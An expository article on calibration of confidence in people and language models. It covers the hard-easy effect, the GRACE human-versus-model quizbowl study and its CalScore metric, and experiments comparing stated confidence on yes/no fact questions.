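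Average confidence on right and wrong answers can be enough to prove miscalibration. The formulas show that a calibrated respondent's average confidence is never below their accuracy when they are right, and never above it when they are wrong. So a model that gets 90% of questions right but averages 80% confidence on those answers must be underconfident at some confidence level. A respondent who gets 60% right and averages 75% confidence on the wrong answers must be overconfident at some level. A calibrated respondent's overall confidence must also equal their accuracy. A respondent who gets 75% right and averages 95% confidence when right and 74% when wrong is within both limits, but their overall confidence is about 90%, so they are overconfident. Averages that meet all three conditions are compatible with perfect calibration.

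### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Whether someone commits to an answer, for example by buzzing in, depends on their threshold for committing as well as their confidence. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions, get 60 right, and can choose whether to commit to each answer.

| | Commits when right (hit rate) | Commits when wrong (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 48 of 60 (80%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
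| Ben | 36 of 60 (60%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |

A stricter threshold removes commitments and adds none, so it can't raise the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. Similarly, a looser threshold can't lower either rate. If Ben loosened his threshold until he matched Ana's 80% hit rate, his false-alarm rate would still be at least 35%. If he tightened it until he matched her 20% false-alarm rate, his hit rate would be at most 60%. No threshold gives him both of Ana's rates, so he must discriminate worse than she does at that point.

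Clara commits on 36 of her 60 right answers (60%) and 4 of her 40 wrong ones (10%). Both rates are lower than Ana's, so a stricter threshold alone may explain the difference.

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting, describes how to plot the two rates at every possible threshold. The result is the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The best point on the curve depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows for people who use forecasts to make decisions. In a quiz where a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one wins, answering is worthwhile at any confidence above 50%. If a wrong answer loses half as many points as a right one wins, the threshold falls to 33%.

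Ana's advantage over Ben might not hold at other thresholds. Ben might do better if both committed only when nearly certain. *A User-Focused Approach* compares an official forecast with an automated one. Their curves cross several times, so which forecast discriminates better depends on the threshold.

Ben's poor rates could also come from an unsteady threshold. A player who tosses a coin before each question and commits only on heads will have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 50% each. Someone who cannot discriminate at all would have the same rates, even though this player's private confidence might separate right answers from wrong ones very well. The comparison therefore shows that Ben's commitments separate right from wrong less well, which may not be true of his confidence. It shows nothing about calibration, because the curve, like the AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidences.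 The same limits apply to the hit rates and false-alarm rates in GRACE.

### The hard-easy effect as noise

Difficulty is another source of apparent overconfidence and underconfidence. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention to what psychologists now call the *hard-easy effect*. People were overconfident on sets of two-option questions when they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident when they got more right. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe 16 of the pair's experiments, in which accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Average confidence rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91, but it varied less than half as much.

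Random error in confidence is enough to produce this. Suppose Nadia gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 60 of 100 hard ones. She would be calibrated if she said "90%" for every easy question and "60%" for every hard one, but she misjudges a fifth of each kind, saying "60%" for 20 easy questions and "90%" for 20 hard ones.

| Answers grouped by | Group | Average confidence | Right | Apparent error |
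|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Easy | 84% | 90% | underconfident by 6 points |
| Difficulty | Hard | 66% | 60% | overconfident by 6 points |
| Confidence | "90%" | 90% | 84% | overconfident by 6 points |
| Confidence | "60%" | 60% | 66% | underconfident by 6 points |

Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 75%, so she has no overall bias. But she looks underconfident on the questions she finds easiest and overconfident in the answers she is surest of. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, found the same reversal in real data. One line of research had concluded that people's probabilities are too cautious, and another that they are too extreme. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing which variable they used to group the judgments. They then reproduced both results with a model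 in which people form a true judgment and random error alters it when they report it.

The error also lowers Nadia's average confidence when she is right, from 78% to 77%, and raises it when she is wrong, from 66% to 70%. This noise does not make her overconfident or underconfident overall.

A respondent may also pull their confidence towards a familiar level because they can't tell exactly how hard a question is. Moore and Healy's theory of this effect, as Collins explains it in *Overconfidence*, is that people have imperfect information about how well they have done. When that information is weak, it is sensible to rely partly on how well one usually does. For example, if a respondent's usual level is 70%, their confidence might end up halfway between 70% and their real chance of being right.

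| Questions | Right | Confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 82.5% | underconfident by 12.5 points |
| Hard | 35% | 52.5% | overconfident by 17.5 points |

The two errors have the same cause, although they look like opposites. If the respondent answers equal numbers of each kind of question, their confidence is 74% when right and 55% when wrong. Someone with the same accuracy and perfect calibration would have 79% and 39%.

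This respondent passes the test for real underconfidence, since 95% of the answers given with 82.5% confidence are right. Nadia, whose errors are random, fails it because she is overconfident at the top of her scale. Both show a hard-easy effect, so a researcher would have to group their answers by confidence to tell them apart.

### How much of the effect is arithmetic

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of the measured hard-easy effect (overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones) comes from how psychologists calculate it. Part of the problem is the confidence scale, which runs from 50% to 100% when a question has two options. Someone who gets every question right therefore cannot be overconfident, and someone who gets half or fewer right cannot be underconfident. At the ends of the scale, random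 error can only move a rating inward, down from 100% or up from 50%.

The other part is that overconfidence is confidence *minus accuracy*, so luck in the accuracy figure affects both overconfidence and the accuracy it is compared with. Juslin and colleagues imagine four groups whose true accuracy and confidence are all 75%. By luck, two groups score 80% and two score 70%. The first two look underconfident by 5 points and the other two overconfident by 5, so luck alone produces a perfect hard-easy effect.

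This matters for an early result from Lichtenstein and colleagues, who divided 50 graduate students, and the questions they had answered, by how well the students did. On the hard questions, the weakest students got 34% right with an average confidence of 68%, while the strongest got 69% right with an average confidence of 71%. But the same answers were used to pick out the weak students and to measure their accuracy, so bad luck could both put a student in the weak group and lower that group's score. Lichtenstein and colleagues checked the division of the questions by giving a hard test and an easy test to two new groups, and found much the same calibration. They report no such check for the division of the students.

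Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own data sets for both problems. They used a model to estimate the size of the random slips, and measured difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After the corrections, it fell by 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. They warn that errors in the assumptions behind the corrections could add up, although either correction alone reduced the effect by about a third.

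Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect must appear. If *d* is accuracy on a test and *f* is average confidence, then across a series of tests there will be a hard-easy effect whenever

$$\text{sd}(f)\times\text{corr}(d,f) < \text{sd}(d)$$

where sd is the standard deviation and corr the correlation. The condition holds for a student who rushes through the experiment giving random ratings, because the correlation is then zero. It also holds for a respondent who is perfectly calibrated on every question, because luck makes accuracy vary from test to test more than confidence does. Merkle found that the effect disappears only when respondents are nearly certain about every question. Since good and bad judges both show it, its presence can't tell us which kind of judge we have. Its *size* might still be informative,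 because luck alone would produce only a small effect on long tests.

In the standard model of simple visual judgments, confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones as the task gets easier. Errors on easy displays are rare and usually happen when the evidence only just favours the wrong option, so confidence in them is low. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, showed that this pattern depends on assuming that people have no separate evidence about how clear the display is. With enough such evidence, an ideal judge is more confident on easy displays, whether right or wrong. So rising confidence on wrong answers as questions get easier need not be a fault.

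### Motivation and tricky questions

The best-known alternative to noise as an explanation is motivation, the idea that people overrate their answers because they like to think well of themselves. This would explain overconfidence on hard questions but not underconfidence on easy ones. Juslin and colleagues therefore looked for overconfidence where noise would not produce it. Among studies that chose their questions at random from a defined set, such as all the large cities of Germany, they found none in which people got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident. But confidence cannot exceed 100%, which leaves little room for overconfidence on easy questions and weakens this evidence against motivation. Juslin and colleagues also allow that self-flattery may affect people's judgments about their own intelligence or prospects, which differ from factual judgments such as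 whether New York is north of Rome.

Michael and colleagues found a hard-easy effect in language models too, and they suggest that motives might be expected to bias models less than people. The finding therefore favours an explanation that works without motives, though motives could still bias people.

Another possible explanation for overconfidence is the choice of questions. People who write quizzes like surprising facts, so they include too many questions for which a sensible guess is wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example "Are potatoes native to Ireland or Bolivia?" Choosing the country you associate with potatoes is a rule of thumb that may work well for other questions, but it gives the wrong answer here. Their weakest students scored 34% on the hard questions, which is worse than blind guessing. Misleading questions would produce such a score, but sorting students by their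 scores would also have lowered it.

Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that overconfidence should disappear when researchers choose questions at random. Juslin and colleagues tested this on 130 sets of results:

| Questions | Sets of results | Confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the experimenter | 95 | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| Drawn at random | 35 | 73% | 72% | 1 point |

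People were equally confident on chosen and random questions but got more of the random ones right. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had already objected in 1992 that random questions are easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain why people were less overconfident on them. They found overconfidence on random questions when the topic was hard, such as which of two American states had the higher voting rate. Juslin and colleagues responded by comparing sets of equal difficulty. When people got about 65% right, they were overconfident by 10 points on chosen questions and by 5 points on random ones. Selection therefore seems to account for about half of the overconfidence on hard questions, and some or all of the rest could be noise.

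Harvey (1997) did not accept that the two explanations together are enough. He concluded in a review that some overconfidence remains after researchers correct the selection of questions. He also objected that researchers who attribute overconfidence to noise seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain. Erev and colleagues' reversal gives this objection some support, since "overconfident" can describe either a group of hard questions or a group of confident answers.

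*Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) argues that rational people can often be expected to be miscalibrated, so failing a calibration test does not by itself show that a respondent is irrational. A person who has no way of knowing that a quiz is full of trick questions will be too confident in their answers, even if they judged each one sensibly on the evidence they had. Dorst proposes working out how far a rational respondent would depart from calibration on the test, then comparing real respondents with that prediction instead of with perfect calibration.

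## A live quiz competition between people and models

Sung and colleagues built GRACE on quizbowl, an academic trivia game in which players can interrupt the question by buzzing. A moderator reads a paragraph of clues to a single answer, starting with the most obscure, and whoever buzzes must answer at once. In the GRACE matches, a right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one lost 5 and the moderator continued reading for the other team.

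The answer to one question was Vincent van Gogh's self-portraits. The first clue described an artist who had used a relative's genetic samples to clone "a certain feature", and the last mentioned a Dutch artist's portraits of himself with a bandaged ear. GPT-4o interrupted during the second sentence, answered "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points. The human team waited until the last sentence and answered correctly.

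Players who wait get easier clues, but the other team may buzz first. Players therefore decide at each clue whether they are sure enough to answer, which lets researchers observe their confidence several times per question.

### The questions and the players

Six writers and ten editors, all experienced in quizbowl, produced 243 questions of about five sentences each. They worked in an interface that showed GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence, and they had to keep the guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence. For example, when GPT-3.5 correctly answered "three" from a clue about the characters in the title of a Chinese classic, the editor rewrote the text so that it would guess wrong. Editors also checked that every clue was accurate and pointed to only one answer, so that wrong guesses could not be blamed on flawed questions.

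The questions were hard for stronger models too. GPT-4 got 7% right after a fifth of the clues, 31% after three-fifths and 52% after all of them. GPT-4o did about the same. On an older set of questions, also written to trick computers, GPT-4 got 80% right after three-fifths of the clues.

Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, a small open model) played 93 matches, 55 between people and a model and 38 between two human teams. The human players averaged five and a half years of quizbowl experience.

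A match records only the answers players give, so it can't show how often a player had the right answer in mind but didn't buzz. Sung and colleagues therefore also ran a survey in which fifteen players worked alone through 35 to 40 of the questions. After each clue, they wrote down their best guess and said whether they would buzz.

### How a model buzzed

A language model can't interrupt, so Sung and colleagues worked out in advance when it would buzz. They split each question into clues of about 13 words and gave the model the first clue, then the first two, and so on, together with similar questions from past quizzes as examples. They recorded its guess each time and added up the logarithms of the guess's token probabilities. The model buzzed at the first clue where this sum was above a threshold, which was −0.03 for the GPT models and −0.05 for Mistral.

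Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a GPT model buzzed when the probability of the exact wording of its guess was above $e^{-0.03}$, or about 97%. Mistral's threshold was about 95%. Suppose GPT-4 produces a three-token guess with token probabilities of 0.995, 0.99 and 0.99. Their logarithms add up to −0.025, which is above −0.03, so the model buzzes. If the middle token had a probability of 0.98, the sum would be −0.035 and the model would not buzz.

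Sung and colleagues took these thresholds from a 2023 event in which expert players competed against ChatGPT on ordinary quizbowl questions. To win matches, they chose the values that would most often let the model answer correctly before an average player did. The method did not tie a buzz to any particular chance of being right. Buzzes did not depend on stated confidence.

### Who won, and who buzzed too soon

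GPT-4o, the best model, won 14 of its 18 games against people, according to *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*, the results page of QANTA, the University of Maryland project that ran the event. GPT-4 won 9 of 18 and Mistral won 3 of 20.

Sung and colleagues analyzed buzzes rather than scores. At their peak, the top quarter of human teams had over twice as many correct buzzes per match as the best model, and for most of the question, half of the human teams had more than GPT-4. Both GPT models made many more wrong buzzes per match than people did, especially on the early clues. Yet for most of the question, both models' guesses were more accurate than those of the bottom three-quarters of people in the survey. Sung and colleagues concluded that the models had enough knowledge but were bad at estimating when their guesses were right. Several players called GPT-4 "too aggressive", and one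 wrote that the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at gauging how well they knew it.

GPT-4o fits this account less well than GPT-4. Sung and colleagues compared the ratio of correct to incorrect buzzes in each subject, and GPT-4's ratio was worse than people's in every subject, while GPT-4o's was slightly better. GPT-4o made more incorrect buzzes than people did, but it also made enough additional correct ones to have a higher ratio.

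The models did best on clues that named something closely tied to the answer, however obscure. The neighbourhood of Midwood led them to Brooklyn, and the protein TRF2 to telomeres. They did worst when a clue described a thing without naming it, or when several answers seemed plausible. A question about the novelist Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston, and GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston". Some wrong answers were much stranger. When the correct answer was Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe", and no human player gave an answer that far off.

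### Buzzing when right and when wrong

The main result about confidence comes from the survey. For each player, Sung and colleagues calculated how often the player buzzed at clues where the player's guess was right (the hit rate) and at clues where it was wrong (the false-alarm rate). They did the same for the models. Both rates include only guesses up to the first buzz.

On most questions, people buzzed more than half the time when they were right, while the models buzzed less than 45% of the time. When they were wrong, the models usually buzzed more often than people did, GPT-4 most of all. As more clues appeared, people became more likely to buzz on a right answer and models became less likely. Sung and colleagues describe the models as overconfident in wrong answers and underconfident in right ones.

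People and models did not have the same reasons to buzz, however. With 10 points for a right answer and −5 for a wrong one, a buzz gains points on average at any confidence above one in three. That ignores the value of waiting for another clue, and the cost of giving the other team a free run at the question. The survey had no opponent and used different points. A wrong buzz still cost 5, but a right one earned between 0 and 20 depending on how early it came. If the reward fell evenly from 20 to 0, as it does in the formula that Sung and colleagues used to rank the players, the break-even point rose as the question went on:

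| Clues seen | Points for a right answer | Buzzing gains points above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 24% |
| 50% | 10 | 33% |
| 90% | 2 | 71% |

The GPT models' threshold stayed at 97% throughout. A token probability of 97% can go with a much lower chance of being right, so the models did not necessarily require three times as much certainty as people. But the design did not make the models' threshold equal to people's.

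Builders of quiz systems often set cautious thresholds on purpose. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) describes an entry to a later QANTA competition with the same scoring. Its designers calculated that a buzz gains points on average when the chance of being right is above one in three, but as a margin of safety they had the system buzz only when its stated confidence was at least 90%. At a stated confidence of 60%, the system would not buzz, even though buzzing would be expected to gain points. The GRACE measure would therefore make the system look unsure of its right answers, even though it was silent because of the threshold its designers chose.

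A cautious threshold could explain the models' low hit rate, but it would also lower their false-alarm rate, which was higher than people's. The models therefore separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people did, at least at the thresholds used. This part of the GRACE result holds despite the difference in incentives.

This result concerns discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and doesn't show underconfidence in right answers. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 90% to each of its right answers would never have buzzed, because the threshold was 97%. The low hit rate means only that the probability of the exact wording was usually below that threshold, and both length and alternative wordings lower that probability. Sung and colleagues report that most answers had three or four words. A four-token answer needs an average probability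 of more than 99% per token to reach 97%. The prompt asked for the title of a Wikipedia page, which should have reduced the problem of alternative wordings without removing it.

Accuracy also affects the hit rates, because each one covers a respondent's own right guesses. GPT-4 was more accurate than most of the people for most of the question, so its right guesses must include some at clues where most people had no idea. Some doubt about those answers would be reasonable.

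The finding that models buzz less as clues accumulate may result from how buzzes are counted. Suppose a model has the right answer from the first clue onwards in ten questions. In four of them, the answer's probability is above the threshold immediately, so the model buzzes and the later clues are not counted. In the other six, the answer is a long name whose probability never exceeds the threshold. The model's hit rate is 40% at the first clue and zero at every later one, though its confidence has not changed. People's buzzes are counted the same way, yet their hit rate rose. The scoring does not explain this rise either, because a late buzz in the survey needed more confidence to be worthwhile. The evidence that people grew more confident is therefore stronger than the evidence that models did not.

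### Questions chosen for confident mistakes

A more serious problem is how the writers chose their clues. Besides keeping GPT-3.5's guess wrong for as long as possible, they were also supposed to keep its confidence in *correct* guesses low until the last two sentences, and Sung and colleagues encouraged clues that produced confident *wrong* guesses. The writers therefore selected for high confidence when GPT-3.5 was wrong and low confidence when it was right, which is the pattern that GRACE then found in other models.

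The writers did not select questions against people in this way. They used their experience to make the questions easier for people as they went on, and the editors removed anything unclear. Psychologists had met the same problem in studies of people, who look more overconfident on questions an experimenter has chosen than on questions drawn at random. If the GRACE writers had instead seen a quizbowl player's guesses and kept the clues that made the player confidently wrong, people might well have done worse.

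How much this matters depends on how many of GPT-3.5's weaknesses GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral share. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80% on the older questions to 31% on the new ones, which suggests that they share many, though the new questions may also be harder for everyone. Sung and colleagues did not compare people's and models' buzzes on ordinary questions, so the effect of the selection is unknown. Choosing questions this way is sensible for finding where models fail and keeping a benchmark difficult, but it is a poor way to test whether models are more overconfident than people in general.

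### CalScore

People in GRACE never gave their confidence as a percentage, so expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score can't be calculated for them. To take people's performance into account, Sung and colleagues devised CalScore, which scores a model's confidence at every clue and gives more weight to clues at which few people have the answer yet.

At clue *t*, let $g_t$ be 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, let $c_t$ be its confidence, and let $h_t$ be the share of people who have already answered correctly. For one question,

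$$\text{CalScore} = 1 - r\Bigl(\text{mean over clues of } (1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t\Bigr), \qquad r(x) = \frac{\sigma(x)-\sigma(-1)}{\sigma(1)-\sigma(-1)}$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The function *r* converts an average between −1 and 1 into a number between 0 and 1. CalScore is an error, so lower is better, and a model's overall score is its average over all the questions. Leaving out the factor $(1-h_t)$ gives an unadjusted error that takes no account of people.

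Suppose a question has three clues. The model is wrong at the first and right at the other two.

| Clue | Correctness | Confidence | People already right | Unadjusted term | Adjusted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.90 | +0.36 |
| Average | | | | +0.20 | −0.013 |
| Error | | | | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The adjustment raises the error because the model made its mistake early, when nobody else knew the answer, and gave its best answer late, when most people already knew it. Sung and colleagues intended this, because a confident mistake is most dangerous when the listener can't spot it, and a right answer is less useful to someone who already knows it.

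They calculated CalScore for six models, once with token probabilities and once with verbalised confidence. The token measure was the plain average of the token probabilities, whereas the buzzes had depended on their product. An answer can therefore score well on this measure even if it was far below the threshold for a buzz.

| Model | Stated: ECE | Stated: unadjusted | Stated: CalScore | Token: ECE | Token: unadjusted | Token: CalScore |
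|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.259 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.388 | 0.672 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o | 0.224 | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.353 | 0.654 | 0.661 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.392 | 0.685 | 0.719 | 0.339 | 0.651 | 0.679 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.570 | 0.739 | 0.803 | 0.829 | 0.825 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.843 | 0.397 | 0.675 | 0.718 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.784 | 0.790 | 0.881 | 0.677 | 0.766 | 0.846 |

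Stated confidence did better than token probability for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 2, but worse for Mistral and both Llama 3.1 models, with the largest difference in the 8B model. For every model, the same method did better on the ECE and the Brier score, so the result isn't peculiar to CalScore. However, the prompt for stated confidence allowed a model to answer "None" if it didn't know, and the prompt for token probability did not. The two halves of the table may therefore score different answers as well as different measures of confidence.

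The Brier scores are the plainest evidence of miscalibration in GRACE. They range from 0.266 for GPT-4o's stated confidence to 0.774 for Llama 2's token probabilities. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than any of the six models did. Since the ECEs are also large and the models were usually wrong until late in the question, most of the error must be overconfidence. This conclusion doesn't depend on buzzes or thresholds, but it is based on questions that writers had chosen to mislead a model, and it includes no comparison with people.

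### What CalScore rewards

CalScore is hard to interpret as a measure of calibration. Suppose a model is right at six of a question's ten clues and gives 60% confidence at each of them. It is perfectly calibrated, and its unadjusted error is 0.44. If it gives 100% confidence every time instead, the error falls to 0.39, even though its Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40. This happens because each right answer adds the model's confidence to the total and each wrong answer subtracts it. A model can therefore lower its error by always giving 100% confidence if it is right more often than not, or 0% if it is wrong more often than not.

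CalScore gives a model little credit even for correctly reporting that it doesn't know the answer. A model that is wrong at every clue and reports 0% confidence each time has an ECE and a Brier score of zero, but its CalScore is 0.5. Because CalScore includes accuracy, a less accurate model will tend to look worse calibrated even if it judges its answers equally well.

The best possible score also depends on the people. In the three-clue example, a model that was right at every clue with 100% confidence would still have an error of 0.12, because some people had answered by the second clue. The same model would have an error of 0 on ECE and the Brier score, so the size of a CalScore error can't be compared directly with theirs. Sung and colleagues do compare them, and take the higher CalScore errors of most models as a sign that the older measures underestimate the problem.

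The weighting also affects the comparison with people. Models get most of their right answers late in the question, where CalScore discounts the clues, while early mistakes keep nearly their full weight. A model with well-judged confidence on late clues therefore gets less credit for it than its share of the answers would suggest. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much a model helps people who don't yet know the answer, which is different from measuring whether its confidence matches its accuracy. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), a university magazine article about the project, illustrates the idea behind the score with an example where people and an AI give the same wrong answer. If the people are 25% sure and the AI is 75% sure, the people score better.

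It is also unclear how the published scores were calculated. Under the printed formula, the weighting should lower the error of a model that is wrong at almost every clue, because it shrinks each negative term. Instead, the weakest models show the largest increases. Llama 2's error with token probabilities, for instance, rises from 0.825 to 0.921. The description that Sung and colleagues published with their code gives a different formula, which counts a wrong answer as 0 instead of −1 and omits the conversion by *r*. With that formula, the adjusted error can never be lower than the unadjusted one. If the published scores were calculated with it, the formula alone would explain why every model does worse after the human adjustment.

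A worked example in the lead author's doctoral thesis, *Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text* (Sung, 2025), adds to the doubt. Sung gives a CalScore of 0.18, which would be very good, to a model that is wrong at three clues out of four. She adds the four terms instead of averaging them as the formula requires, and reports *r* without subtracting it from 1. Following the formula gives 0.58.

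The thesis also proposes a second score that is closer to the game. It treats confidence as the chance of buzzing at each clue if the model has not buzzed already. In the three-clue example, the model would buzz at the first clue with probability 0.8, at the second with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and at the third with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. It is right only at the last two, so it has a 19% chance of a correct buzz. After allowing for people who answer first, the error is 0.83. This score penalizes early overconfidence, because a model that gives a wrong answer with 100% confidence at the first clue cannot buzz again. But it is an even worse measure of calibration. A model whose confidence is accurately 10% at each of several early clues will probably have buzzed at one of them before it reaches a clue it can answer correctly. All six models score between 0.88 and 0.99, with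 either kind of confidence.

### How far the result extends

The hit rates and false-alarm rates come from a survey of fifteen people, whom Sung and colleagues split into a stronger and a weaker half of seven or eight. They based the split on the same buzzes they later analysed, which would exaggerate the difference between the halves. This bias matters less for the comparison with models, since both halves buzzed more than 50% of the time when right. One participant's burst of wrong buzzes near the end of the questions was enough to show up in the results.

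All the players had spent years practising when to buzz, which is a large part of being good at quizbowl. Sung and colleagues warn that the outcome of such comparisons can depend heavily on which people take part. This result supports a claim about experienced players, and people who had never played might have done much worse.

These models are now old, with the GPT-4 version dating from June 2023 and the GPT-4o version from August 2024. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two tournaments in 2025 that used newer systems. Human players drafted AI teammates from 16 systems built on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and both the people and the AIs could buzz. People were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes, and the AIs on 29.4%. Teams could mute an AI that was losing them points, which probably prevented some wrong buzzes and narrowed the gap.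 One AI buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence on a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The answer was Christ, and its teammates asked to mute it immediately.

These figures are the share of buzzes that were wrong, not the share of wrong guesses that led to a buzz. A respondent who knows less or takes more risks will have a higher share of wrong buzzes without being any worse at judging their own answers. At 10 points for a right answer and −5 for a wrong one, the AIs' buzzes still earned about 5.6 points on average, against 7 for the people's. The tournaments are not an independent check on GRACE, because several of the same researchers ran them and the question writers again targeted known weaknesses of AI. According to QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, one of the questions that worked best against the AIs was about the composer Clara Schumann. People often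 waited on it, while AI systems confidently named Liszt or Chopin.

Gor and colleagues found one weakness that a different threshold would not fix. When people and their AI teammates disagreed about an answer, using the AIs' reported confidence to pick the right one worked hardly better than chance. This is partly because the builders of the 16 systems produced confidence in different ways, so an answer with 93% confidence from one system was not necessarily more likely to be right than an answer with 87% from another.

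Outside quizbowl, some newer models have done as well as a person. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models and one human tester, who got 70.5% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.105 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence. On questions nobody could know the answer to, the best-calibrated models and the human tester were slightly underconfident.

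## Experiments that put the same questions to people and models

In GRACE, people decided for themselves when to buzz, while a fixed threshold on token probabilities determined when the models did. Other researchers have put the same questions to people and models and asked both to state their confidence, usually as a percentage. In some of these experiments, models were far more overconfident than people, and in others there was little difference. Only one experiment has published figures from which we can work out confidence on right and wrong answers separately. The models in that experiment were more confident than people on both.

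### Yes/no questions built from facts

For *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training. (This is not the team of Sung and colleagues, who ran GRACE.) They took facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and used rules of logic to derive new ones. For example, if Richard Brautigan influenced the novelist Haruki Murakami, then Murakami was influenced by Brautigan, and if a place is in Kyoto, it is also in Japan. They used GPT-4o to turn the derived facts into 10,000 questions beginning "Is it true that", 1,000 in each of ten subjects.

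Five models answered all the questions. The researchers prompted them to reason step by step, choose the more likely answer even if unsure, and then estimate the probability that it was correct. The people came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000 that the researchers had checked by hand for ambiguity. The people, but not the models, earned a bonus under a rule that made it best to report their true confidence, similar to the lottery-ticket swap that Massoni and colleagues used.

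On all 10,000 questions, GPT-4o got 63% right with an average confidence of 94%, and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, got 73% right with an average confidence of 95%. The fairest comparison with people uses only the 2,000 questions that both answered:

| Respondent | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Standard deviation of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points | 20 points |
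| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 points | 5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 points | 11 points |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 points | 6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 points | 8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 points | 4 points |

GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss, so something about the questions must have repeatedly led it to the wrong answer.

People's measured overconfidence depends slightly on which participants are included. Sun and colleagues excluded 43 of the 588 people who finished because they had rated at least half of their answers below 50%. Such a rating makes little sense on a yes/no question because it implies that the other answer is more likely. With everyone included, the published averages for each round combine to about 67% confidence and 65% accuracy, so people's overconfidence falls to 1 or 2 percentage points. The difference from the models is large with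 or without the excluded participants.

Sun and colleagues do not report average confidence on right and wrong answers, but we can estimate it from their other figures. The gap between the two averages is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{r\,\sigma}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between confidence and being right, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of confidence, and $a$ is accuracy. For people, the correlation is about 0.22, which gives a gap of about 10 points. For GPT-4o and o1, the correlations are a little higher, but confidence varied so little that the gap is only about 4 points.

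| Respondent | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 73% | about 64% |
| GPT-4o | about 95% | about 91% |
| o1 | about 97% | about 93% |

The models were nearly 30 points surer than people of their wrong answers, which agrees with GRACE. They were also more than 20 points surer than people of their right answers, whereas GRACE found the opposite. GPT-4o's confidence when wrong was 91%, far above its accuracy of 68%, which shows that it was overconfident.

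### Steep slopes on a narrow scale

Sun and colleagues also fitted a straight line to show how accuracy changes with confidence:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{confidence} - 1)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the predicted accuracy at 100% confidence and $\beta_1$ is the slope. Both would be 1 for a calibrated respondent. The last column of the table below gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in correctness that confidence accounts for.

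| Respondent | Accuracy when fully sure | Slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 2.65 | 0.09 |
| o1 | 92% | 2.61 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 0.42 | 0.003 |

At 100% confidence, people and GPT-4o were about equally overconfident. People's accuracy fell by only about 5 points for each 10-point drop in confidence, so they became less overconfident as they became less sure. At 50% confidence they were slightly underconfident, as 54% of their answers were right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 26 points for each 10-point drop in confidence, so the fitted line predicts that it is overconfident by 16 points when it states 100% and by about 32 points when it states 90%.

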